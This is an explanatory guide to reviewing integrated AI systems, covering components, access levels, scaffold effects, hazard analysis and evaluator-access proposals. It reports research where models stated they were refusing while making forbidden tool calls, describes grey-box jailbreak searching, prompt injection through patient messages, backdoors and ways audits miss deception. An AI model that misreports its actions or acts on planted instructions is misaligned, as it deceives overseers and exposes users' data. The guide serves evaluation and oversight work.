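# Reviewing an Integrated AI System: The Access a Reviewer Needs and What Vendors Provide

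## What an integrated AI system is, who reviews it, and what access means

An integrated AI system is an AI model together with everything an organisation adds to make it useful: written instructions, data sources, connections to other software, filters, monitoring, and the people who run it. Examples include customer-service chatbots and coding assistants that edit files and run programs. Reviewing such a system means reaching a conclusion supported by evidence about how it behaves, usually without being able to see all of it.

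### Models and systems

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the London security think tank RUSI, defines a model as the trained neural network, including its architecture and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A system is a specific application built around that model, with a user interface, data pipelines, safety filters and a setting in which people use it. One model can underlie many systems with very different risks. The same language model may answer questions about library opening hours in one product and move money in another. Tests of the model alone are relevant to both products but are not enough to assess the risks of either.

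IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, breaks an AI agent (a system that plans and takes several steps towards a goal) into its components. Version 1.5, of May 2026, added controls, logging and monitoring to the core list. With retrieval, routing and the operator's own procedures included as well, the parts of a typical system are these:

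- The model is the trained network that turns an input into an output.
- The system prompt is a standing set of written instructions that gives the model its role and its limits.
- Retrieval is a search step that finds relevant documents and puts them in front of the model before it answers.
- Memory is information that the system keeps from earlier exchanges and feeds back to the model later.
- Tools let the model act on other software, for instance by writing to a database, and permissions set which tools and data it may use.
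- Input and output filters check what goes into the model and what comes out, and block what breaks the rules.
- Routing sends each request to one of several models or ways of responding.
- Monitoring records what the live system does and flags trouble for people to look at.
- Human approval means that a person must agree before the system takes certain actions.
- Operating procedures are the rules by which staff run the system, such as who may change the prompt and who reads the alerts.

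The system's configuration is the group of settings that shape its behaviour without changing the model (prompt, permissions, routing, filters and their thresholds). Its safeguards are the parts meant to prevent or catch harmful behaviour, such as a filter or a human approval step.

GOV.UK Chat, which answers the British public's questions about government services, has most of these parts. Its builders describe them in unusual detail in *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, and *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, a 2026 blog post from the Government Digital Service. A user types a question into the GOV.UK app. Pattern-matching code rejects the question if it finds a phone number, email address or card number. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, then sorts the question into a category, such as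 a greeting or a request for advice, which determines how the system responds. For a question about guidance, the system searches about 100,000 government pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages, for the passages closest in meaning. Claude writes an answer under instructions to use only those passages. A language model then checks the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice, and only a draft that passes reaches the user. The system keeps questions and answers for 12 months, and automated monitoring flags possible problems for staff.

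The GOV.UK app's chatbot lacks some parts that an integrated system can have. It has no tools for changing other systems, because it takes no actions on a user's behalf. No official approves an answer before the user sees it, but the user gets links to the source pages and a reminder to check them. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the chatbot first ran on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude, so a review from its early days would concern a different system with the same name.

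An integrated system can also fail because of how its parts interact. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace support chatbot to which an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside classification service labels the result a mental-health crisis, a language model writes a reply to match, and the company ends up with a formal report about ordinary stress. This mechanism is plausible, and a test of the language model alone would miss it because the classification service assigns the damaging label before the language model runs.

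### Who owns the parts

In that example, someone other than the employer owned the classification service, which is normal. GOV.UK Chat uses a model that Anthropic trained. Amazon hosts the model and supplies the search technology, and the Government Digital Service wrote the prompts and the code that connects these parts.

A model vendor is the company that trains a model and serves it to others (here, Anthropic). An integrator builds the system around the model (here, the Government Digital Service). A customer buys or adopts the finished system for its own work. GOV.UK Chat has no separate customer because the Government Digital Service runs the system it built. A local council that bought a similar chatbot from a software firm would be a customer, separated from the model vendor by the software firm.

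Many actors in the AI supply chain occupy several positions at once, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which used more than 13,000 public documents to map the links between about 9,700 organisations. OpenAI, for example, is a research laboratory, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. When a model vendor sells its own assistant, it is also the integrator, so a reviewer deals with one company instead of two or three. The map omits private deals because it relies on public documents, so a reviewer cannot count on finding a particular product's suppliers in it.

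When several companies own parts of a system, each can generally see and control only the parts it manages, as Neumann and Singh point out. Even the number of parts depends on who is looking. A content-moderation service looks like a single box to an outside auditor, but the company that runs it sees a model, a set of filters, a review queue and a layer of customisation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that nobody along the chain understands the entire system, since users know best what they will do with it but may not know about failures that the developer has already found. A reviewer therefore cannot learn everything about the system from one company, even if that company is willing to help.

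### Four kinds of reviewer

A reviewer is anyone outside the team that built the system who must reach a conclusion about it. The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the decision the review will inform.

A customer's reviewer must decide whether the organisation should use a product, for which work and with what restrictions. This reviewer may have a contract with the integrator but no relationship with the model vendor.

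A certifier decides whether a system, or a company's way of managing it, meets a set standard. Under the EU's AI Act, systems for high-risk uses go through a conformity assessment, carried out by either the provider or a designated outside organisation called a "notified body". In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, checks the certifiers themselves, as the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explains.

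An independent evaluator of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) must decide whether the developer's safety claims hold, or whether a model can do something dangerous. Two such evaluators are METR, which measures how far AI can carry out substantial tasks, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue their own goals. Separately from any duties attached to products, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test for dangerous capabilities and probe their models with hostile inputs.

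A public authority must decide whether a company has met its legal duties, or what risk a system poses to the public. Some authorities test systems themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. It also tried to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat, which means getting the chatbot to produce output outside its intended use. DSIT reports that the institute found the chatbot resilient overall but warned that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail.

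These reviewers rely on one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited. Taken strictly, this means a customer's reviewer depends on work that only others can do.

The terms "evaluation", "audit" and "assurance" overlap in ordinary use. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or system, or of the organisation that runs it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. The UK government uses "assurance" more broadly, to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, which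 the developer, the deploying firm or a third party can do. Running a thousand test questions through a chatbot is an evaluation, and it becomes part of an audit when an auditor uses the results to check what the company has said.

### What access means

Access is what a reviewer can see and do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds "outside-the-box".

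With black-box access, a reviewer chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. This may be enough for some questions. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, gives the example in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) of checking whether an application has produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes. A reviewer could submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the decisions. But the reviewer could not study the system's parts separately. If a chatbot declines to answer, the refusal may have come from the input filter, the model or the output filter, and the reviewer may be unable to tell which. This limit is why black-box access is disputed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the necessary minimum, while Casper and colleagues consider it too little for a rigorous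 audit.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Suppose a reviewer is looking for a wording that gets a model to give forbidden instructions. The model refuses two attempts, but the probabilities show that the second wording made compliance a thousand times more likely than the first. The reviewer now knows to build on the second wording, whereas a black-box tester would have seen only two refusals.

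White-box access is full access to the model. The reviewer can inspect its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input) and its gradients (which show how a small change would alter the output), and can fine-tune it (train it further). For example, a reviewer can fine-tune a model to stop refusing requests for help with cyberattacks, then test whether it can help with them. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the reviewer can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

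Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built the system and run it, including source code, documents, training data, deployment details, and internal test results. A reviewer with this access might read the developer's test results, notice that nobody tried questions in Welsh, and start by testing those.

Other authors define these levels of access differently. Brundage and colleagues count access to a model's written-out reasoning (its "chain of thought") as grey-box, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that black-box testers sometimes get it. Hurel and colleagues include fine-tuning in grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues say it requires white-box or de facto white-box access. The label "grey-box" is therefore of little use in a review unless the reviewer lists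 what the access included. The reviewer should also state how much time they had, which Charnock and colleagues treat separately from access to the model and information about it. They note that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

All these terms were developed for models. In an integrated system they apply to each part separately, and access to some parts is usually much greater than to others. The Government Digital Service can read all of its own code and prompts, but it did not train Claude and knows it mainly through queries and whatever Anthropic chooses to explain. An outside reviewer invited by the service would have the same access.

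A vendor channel is any way a vendor lets outsiders query, inspect or learn about its system. Examples include a public chat window and a desk in the vendor's office for an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's.

A trace is the step-by-step record of one run. For GOV.UK Chat, a full trace would hold the question, its category, the passages the search returned, the draft, the filter's result and the final answer. With a trace, a reviewer can tell whether a bad answer came from the search or the writing.

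A claim is a specific, checkable statement about the system that the review should support or reject. "GOV.UK Chat is safe" does not qualify. Civil Service World reported the Government Digital Service's figure of 90% accuracy in tests. That comes closer, but a reviewer would still have to ask which questions the testers used, which version of the system they tested, and who marked the answers.

### The order of a review

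A reviewer first establishes the boundary of the system and the claims to test. For each claim, the reviewer works out the minimum access needed to support or reject it, and only then looks at what the vendors offer, from public interfaces to embedded assessments. This order matters because reviewers who start from the access available tend to ask only the questions they can answer with it. If a vendor offers too little access, the reviewer asks for more, and may need a secure arrangement or a legal right to overcome the vendor's objections.

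The reviewer then checks that the system under test is the one in use, tests it as a whole from the outside, and compares the results with documents, logs, interviews and the vendor's own assurance material. In the final report, the reviewer either gives a conclusion on each claim or records a scope limitation, meaning a matter on which they could not get enough evidence to conclude.

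## Setting the boundary of the system and the claims to be tested

A reviewer can usually find test results for the model inside a product before finding any for the product itself, because model vendors publish scores at release and outside evaluators test many of the same models. Those results are not enough to determine how the product behaves.

### Four ways the rest of the system changes the outcome

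Configuration can change behaviour while the model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained for six weeks about the quality of its work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the cause was three changes to the product, not to the model's weights. A customer who retested only the model would therefore have found nothing wrong. One change added an instruction to the system prompt to give less wordy answers. According to Anthropic, this instruction combined with other prompt changes to make the code worse, and the company withdrew it after four days. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

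A tool call (a command that the model issues to other software) can take effect at once, whereas a written answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models mock tools and tried to get the models to misuse them. In one run, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it also called the tools that query clinical data and export documents, with settings that the rules forbade. A reviewer who graded only the written reply would have recorded a refusal.

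Safeguards can hide a model's failures. Cartagena and Teixeira also ran the models behind software that blocked forbidden tool calls. Less personal data leaked from all six models, but they attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. Someone who saw only the final results might conclude that the models rarely attempted such calls, and would not expect failures when an engineer added a new tool and forgot to put it behind the block. Safeguards can also cause failures. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe filters that search for words such as "self-harm" and treat a public health campaign like a message from a person in crisis. The model may have written a good answer that the user never receives.

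Finally, parts that work alone can fail together. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, described a case from a web research test. If the AI agent could not find the answer, the test's instructions were to return a blank, while the instructions in the software running the agent were to return an answer and set a separate marker to "false". Each instruction makes sense alone, but when given both, some models explained in the answer field why they had no answer, which lowered their scores.

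### What happens when only the surrounding software changes

Researchers call the software around a model its scaffold or harness. It supplies the instructions, runs the tools and determines when the work is finished. Several recent experiments kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold, so any difference in the results comes from the scaffold or from chance.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used 39 tasks in which an agent must rerun the code behind a published paper and report a result. With the same reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of them on a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 94.9% on Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. Even with so few tasks, the gap is much too large to be chance. The scaffold also changed how the model worked, as it read answers off a picture of a chart in 56% of cases on CORE-Agent and 1% on Codex CLI. When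 agents abandoned the original code and read a chart instead, they were right only about half the time.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task on CORE-Agent but only 82.1% on another scaffold, OpenCode, so CORE-Agent is not simply a bad scaffold. An older model, Opus 4.5, scored 82.1% on both, but the two scaffolds gave different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks, so identical scores can include failures on different tasks. The scaffold's effect is sometimes smaller. On a different benchmark, records collected in *Every Eval Ever* (2026) show GPT-5.4 scoring 45.1% on two scaffolds and 36.6% on a third.

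Those experiments measured ability, while others measured whether a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window still refuses them as an agent. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) presented the same requests to the same model in two formats. In the chatbot format, the model received its default system prompt and the request. In the agent format, it also received a role description, instructions for using tools, and descriptions of the tools. The model refused 58% of the harmful requests in the chatbot format and 3% in the agent format.

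Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found a smaller gap that varied by model. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and in versions with tools. Five openly available models refused between 44% and 76% of the chat versions. When given tools under ordinary prompting, they made unsafe tool calls on between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in chat, depending on the model. The tool versions named particular tools, so some of this gap may come from the wording. The 10% figure is for Command R, which scored well because it seldom called a tool. It did so on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

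The system prompt also made a large difference in these experiments. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders, the share of refused requests that still led to unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% for Alibaba's Qwen3. When Cartagena and Teixeira changed only the closing lines of the system prompt, the share of runs without a forbidden call shifted by 21 percentage points for the least affected of their six models and by 57 for the most affected. An integrator writes those lines, so a model vendor's tests cannot cover them.

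The models that Gupta and colleagues tested were small or old by the standards of late 2026. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) included newer ones, such as GPT-5.5, and placed them in harnesses built for scientific work. One harness, DrugAgent, raised one model's compliance with plainly worded harmful requests by 70 percentage points, to 72%. Another, STELLA, left compliance the same as or slightly lower than it was without a harness for all four models.

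The best evidence that scaffolds often matter little comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a preregistered study that scored 60,112 responses from six leading models. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two of the three scaffolds changed the average score across all models and tests by less than a point. The third lowered it by 7.3 points. That scaffold split each question into pieces, sent the pieces to separate copies of the model and combined the answers.

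Part of that drop may come from the test rather than the models. When the third scaffold split a multiple-choice question, it usually lost the answer options, so the copies answered an open question instead. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions could alone move a score by about 5 to 20 points. The averages also hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, even though the average effects are small.

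These results are compatible with the tool experiments, because Gringras scored answers to questions and the others scored actions. In March 2026, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argued that a model's answers could predict an agent's behaviour only if differences in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing had no effect. It called its evidence preliminary. The case is stronger now, but it does not show that systems are always less safe than their models. A system can be more or less safe than its model, by a large or negligible amount, so nobody can work out a product's score by adjusting the model's.

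### What a test of the model can still tell a reviewer

Model tests have the advantage that a set of written questions costs little to run and the result is relevant to every product built on the model. Tests of agents can cost far more. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs and left one model out of a web-browsing test because they expected running it to cost about $20,000. A customer would also have to build a test copy of the product, with made-up records, before testing an agent.

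Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate audits of models as more expensive than audits of the systems around them, because tests for dangerous capabilities need scarce specialists. They also expect the results of model audits to go out of date faster, as people find new ways to get around a model's refusals.

Model results are easier to compare than system results. A buyer can rank two models that answered the same questions under the same conditions, but two products usually differ in their prompts and tools as well. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work had tested four or more of their models with the same scaffold on only two of their nine benchmarks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that a system's score depends partly on its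 harness, much as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator. They still recommend evaluating the whole system, because vendors often keep its workings secret and the parts may not be separable.

Model tests are most valuable for learning the worst a system could do. Gomez and colleagues consider them the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities. If evaluators remove a model's safeguards, give it good tools and still cannot get useful help with making a weapon, ordinary products built on that model are unlikely to provide such help either. This argument depends on the tools being good. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.4 only on CORE-Agent would have seen it solve about half the tasks it could solve on Codex CLI.

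For an everyday product, the vendor's results can show which errors the other parts need to catch. If the model sometimes invents drug doses, the reviewer knows to test the filter with invented doses. But how many of these doses reach a patient depends on the whole product.

### Listing the parts and who can change them

The reviewer first decides what belongs to the product by listing its parts, recording who controls each one, and marking where data and actions go. The reviewer can then identify the harms that might follow and turn each into a claim to test.

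In an invented example, a hospital buys an AI assistant from a software firm, the integrator, to handle patients' messages. A patient logs in to the hospital's website and writes a message. The assistant reads the patient's record, drafts a reply and books an appointment if the patient needs one. The integrator did not train the language model, so its software sends each request to a model vendor's interface and gets text back. An output filter checks the draft, and a nurse approves it before it goes to the patient. The hospital's reviewer has to advise whether to use the assistant, and with what restrictions.

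The reviewer's list might look like this:

| Part | Who controls it | A change that could affect patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patient login | Hospital | Parents can now write from their own accounts about their children |
| Model | Model vendor | The vendor replaces the model with a newer version |
| System prompt | Integrator | A new line asks for shorter replies |
| Record search | Integrator, within permissions that the hospital sets | The search begins to include scanned letters |
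| Booking tool | Integrator and the supplier of the hospital's booking software | The supplier renumbers the clinics |
| Output filter | Integrator | Engineers make it less strict to reduce false alarms |
| Logs and monitoring | Integrator | The integrator keeps logs for 7 days instead of 90 |
| Nurse approval | Hospital | One nurse takes on a second clinic's messages |

A name such as "the model" is not precise enough for this list. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates what identifies a system from the conditions in which it runs. The identifying details include its name, its version and whether it has been fine-tuned. The conditions include how testers access it, its settings, its tools and any limits on use. The hospital's reviewer should record both, because the same model may behave differently through the vendor's public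 chat website and through the integrator's software.

The last column matters because the hospital alone controls only two of these eight parts, and the other companies may not announce their changes. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice while keeping the same name. For each part, the reviewer should therefore ask who can change it and whether they have to tell the hospital.

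Without a limit, the list would include even the patient's phone and the electricity supply. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to safety engineering, recommend including the parts that the system's designers have some control over. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the release of radioactive material is inside the boundary, but the wind that might carry it towards a city is outside. Similarly, the boundary for the hospital's system includes the content of the advice but not whether the patient follows it.

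The people who run the system also belong inside the boundary. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examined an AI tool for safety engineers, and included the on-call engineer and the software that controls whether a report may leave the tool. The analysis identified hazards such as unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed with known errors still in them.

The model also stays inside the boundary, although the hospital cannot inspect it. Leaving it out would make the review tidier, but readers would not know that an important part had gone unexamined.

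### Following the data and the actions

The reviewer next traces one message through the system and marks every point where information moves or the system acts. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose three useful labels for an agent's tools: whether a tool can read or change things, whether its data is confidential, and whether anyone has checked its output. In the hospital, the record search reads confidential data and the booking tool changes the appointment book. Nobody has checked the patient's message, which could contain instructions meant for the model, such as a request to show someone else's test results.

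Tracing the message also shows that records leave the hospital. The integrator's software receives them and passes extracts to the model vendor, so two outside companies handle patients' data.

The reviewer then notices that replies go through the filter and the nurse but bookings do not, a difference the product description left out. The booking tool acts as soon as the model calls it, and the nurse learns of the appointment only from the draft that announces it. The hospital may have bought the assistant believing that a nurse checks everything it does.

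Tracing a realistic request through the drawing can expose a fault that no single part contains. Suppose a mother logs in to her own account and asks for an appointment for her daughter's rash. The login correctly identifies the mother, and the model correctly recognises a request for a skin appointment. The booking tool then books the appointment for the person who logged in, as designed, so it is in the mother's name. Each part followed its specification, but no specification covered what to do when one person writes on behalf of another.

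### Finding the harms with hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding faults of this kind before they hurt anyone. Industries such as aviation use it, and a task force of SAE, an engineering standards body, has published a standard for using it across industries. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*, by the task force's chair, Vernacchia (2025), describes it as the first such standard.

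Older methods divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part will fail and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas explain that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together. Their examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that needed its engines to slow its descent. When its legs unfolded, their sensors falsely signalled touchdown, and the software switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground, as it was instructed to do on touchdown. Engineers knew that the sensors could give false signals, but the software's requirements didn't include this. Thomas (2024) describes the accident as a control problem in which wrong feedback led the computer to give a command that would have been right on the ground.

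STPA looks for such problems in four steps:

1. The analyst names the losses that people want to avoid, such as injury or a leak of private information. The analyst then names the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions.
2. The analyst draws who or what gives commands to each part, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, the analyst asks how it could cause a hazard. It might be missing, or given when it should not be. It might come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it might stop too soon or last too long.
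4. The analyst asks why each of these could happen.

A patient who describes an emergency could die if the nurse steps in too late. This might happen because drafts appear on the nurse's screen in order of arrival, so a message about chest pain sits behind thirty requests for repeat prescriptions. The model may have recognised the emergency and written a sensible draft, but the nurse would not know to read that draft first. A test of the model's medical knowledge would not reveal this problem.

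Doshi and colleagues used a similar analysis to derive rules that a program can check. They imagined an assistant that resolves conflicts in a work calendar. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, the assistant moves a meeting to make room, and its email to a colleague reveals the reason. The researchers started with something people value, privacy, and identified the corresponding loss, a leak of private information. From this they derived a requirement that emails contain only essential details, and then a rule that no email may include information private to someone other than its recipient. They checked the rules in a mathematical model of the assistant, not in a working product. The example shows how to turn a worry into a checkable statement, but not how many hazards the method would miss in practice.

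Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. They helped develop the method, and the comparisons they cite are older than today's AI agents. STPA does not produce probabilities. The hospital can use it to identify wrong bookings as a hazard, but still has to decide how many it would accept. A reviewer with only a few days can skip the formal analysis and ask the questions in step three about every line in the drawing.

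### Five claims for the hospital

The last step is to turn each hazard into a claim. A single accuracy score would be inadequate because errors differ so much in their consequences. Kapoor and colleagues note that tests of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

The hospital's reviewer settles on five claims:

1. Fewer than 1 booking in 1,000 is for the wrong patient.
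2. The assistant never shows one patient's record to another.
3. The filter and the nurse together stop at least 95% of drafts that contain unsafe medical advice.
4. A nurse sees every message that describes an emergency within ten minutes.
5. The integrator tests model changes before use.

The error rate in the first claim is per booking, not per message, because most messages do not lead to a booking and including them would make the rate look smaller. A booking in the mother's name for the daughter's rash counts as wrong. If the assistant makes 200 bookings a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means one wrong booking every five days. The hospital should find out how often its own clerks make this mistake before deciding whether that rate is acceptable. Confirming a rate this low will take many test bookings.

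The second claim allows no exceptions, so one confirmed leak is enough to reject it. No number of tests without a leak can prove it, so the reviewer will also need evidence about what prevents the record search from opening the wrong file. For this claim, a parent with permission to see a child's record does not count as another patient.

The third claim is about the safeguards. The reviewer should record separately which unsafe replies the filter stops and which the nurse stops. If the reviewer counted only those that reached patients, a model that rarely drafts unsafe replies would look the same as one that often does but has an alert nurse checking its drafts. If the nurse catches most of the unsafe replies, the result may not hold when she is busier, such as in winter. Clinicians also need to agree on what "unsafe" means before they see any drafts, or they may adjust the definition to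 fit the results.

The fourth claim depends on staffing as much as on software. The ten-minute limit must apply at three in the morning and on weekends, and to messages where a patient describes a heart attack without using the word "heart".

The fifth claim concerns what a company does, so questioning the assistant cannot settle it. The claim covers both a new version from the model vendor and a decision by the integrator to switch vendors. The reviewer has to find out what the integrator tests and what result would make it reject the new model. The integrator also needs to know that a change is coming, which may depend on whether the model vendor announces it.

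The reviewer should agree on the wording with the integrator before testing starts. Otherwise, a company that dislikes the result can argue about what counted as a wrong booking. Leveson and Thomas also advise analysts to write down any losses they chose to exclude. The hospital's reviewer does not assess whether the assistant saves nurses time, and records that choice so that nobody later assumes the review covered it.

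## Working out the minimum access for each claim

The hospital's reviewer has five claims and must work out what access each one requires. There is no agreed minimum to copy. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which tells developers how they can meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. Hurel and colleagues report, without trying to settle the question, that people in the field do not agree on what "minimum access" means. Several groups have made proposals, but nearly all of them were thinking of model evaluations.

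### The proposals so far

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published the AEF-1 standard in 2025 to set minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its condition on access as "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This sensibly ties the access to the claim, but the reviewer still has to work out what is sufficient. The standard also recommends that evaluators see system prompts, information about training, the developer's own test results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant.

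SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It tests versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safeguards, and its public reports state where access was insufficient. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied the standard to evaluation projects from several countries and found that it fit some of them imperfectly, because AEF-1's drafters had third-party evaluations of developers' systems in mind. A hospital that buys a product from an integrator is even further from that situation.

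Charnock and colleagues put model access, information and time on separate scales. Model access runs from none before release to full white-box access. Information can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive, and covers training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safeguards. Time runs from none before release to more than 20 business days. They combine these scales into three access levels, each including everything in the level before it.

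| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries; versions from different stages of training; a version not trained to refuse; chain of thought; filters that can be switched off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control over how the model picks words; word probabilities; filter responses | Activations and gradients; unrestricted fine-tuning; direct access to the filters |
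| Training data | Topics included and excluded; subjects covered in safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents; how staff selected the data |
| Deployment settings | System prompt; tools and permissions | Settings for tools and data connections | Design of the scaffold |
| Internal tests | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List, design and performance figures | Nothing | Filter thresholds; data used to train refusals |
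| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, so they treat the rest of the system mainly as information about the model. No level includes logs of live use or interviews with the people who approve the system's outputs. A single level also fits a whole system poorly. The hospital's reviewer can test the model with ordinary queries (AL1) but needs to feed drafts straight into the output filter, which Charnock and colleagues place in AL3.

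Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels in a table of seven types of access. Five types concern queries, reading the model's internals, changing them, data, and computing hardware. The other two are especially relevant to systems:

- "Configuration" starts at AL1 with basic documentation, if the developer discloses any. AL2 adds system prompts and AL3 adds all the deployment settings.
- "Environment and scaffolding" covers tools, connections to other systems, login credentials and filters. At AL1 the evaluator gets the model's name, a basic connection and the input and output filters. AL2 adds the ability to run code and wider connections, and AL3 adds the full infrastructure.

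The table has no row for monitoring records or staff. It also differs from the levels it borrows. Charnock and colleagues include the system prompt and the raw chain of thought in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues place both in AL2. A contract that promised "AL1 access" could therefore lead to a dispute over whether it covered either.

Brundage and colleagues start from how much confidence an audit should give its readers, and work back to the access. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

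| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions; filters that can be switched off; some internal documents; key staff | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; removal of every safeguard; samples of training and testing logs; decision and incident records; staff from several teams | Problems in systems or processes outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
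| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several audit teams | Completely new ways to evade checks |

This is the most useful of the proposals for deciding whether more access is worth the price, because its table has a column on what an auditor could miss. It puts the cost of an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, though these estimates are very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it described the two highest levels as not yet feasible.

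The AALs include staff, incidents and decisions, which the other proposals mostly lack. But the AALs describe audits of frontier model developers, and don't cover what happens after another firm connects the model to a hospital's appointment book. An auditor could give the model vendor an excellent AAL-2 report without learning that bookings bypass the nurse.

An older proposal, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), comes closest to covering an integrated system. It proposed a body to set standards for evaluating general-purpose AI in the EU. It includes access to the system as customers will get it, to a version without safeguards, and separately to the core model, the moderation filters, the system prompts and any plug-ins. But it assumes that one provider can supply all of these.

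More recent guidance from governments is narrower. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for third-party evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automatically graded tests of models. It excludes tests of agents and attempts to break safeguards, but refers readers to other work on agents.

### Are outputs enough?

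Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient partly because there are so many possible inputs. A 20-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10^80 forms. Any set of tests covers almost none of them, and auditors choose which to test based on their own ideas about what might go wrong. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, so a tester who never enters the trigger will not see it.

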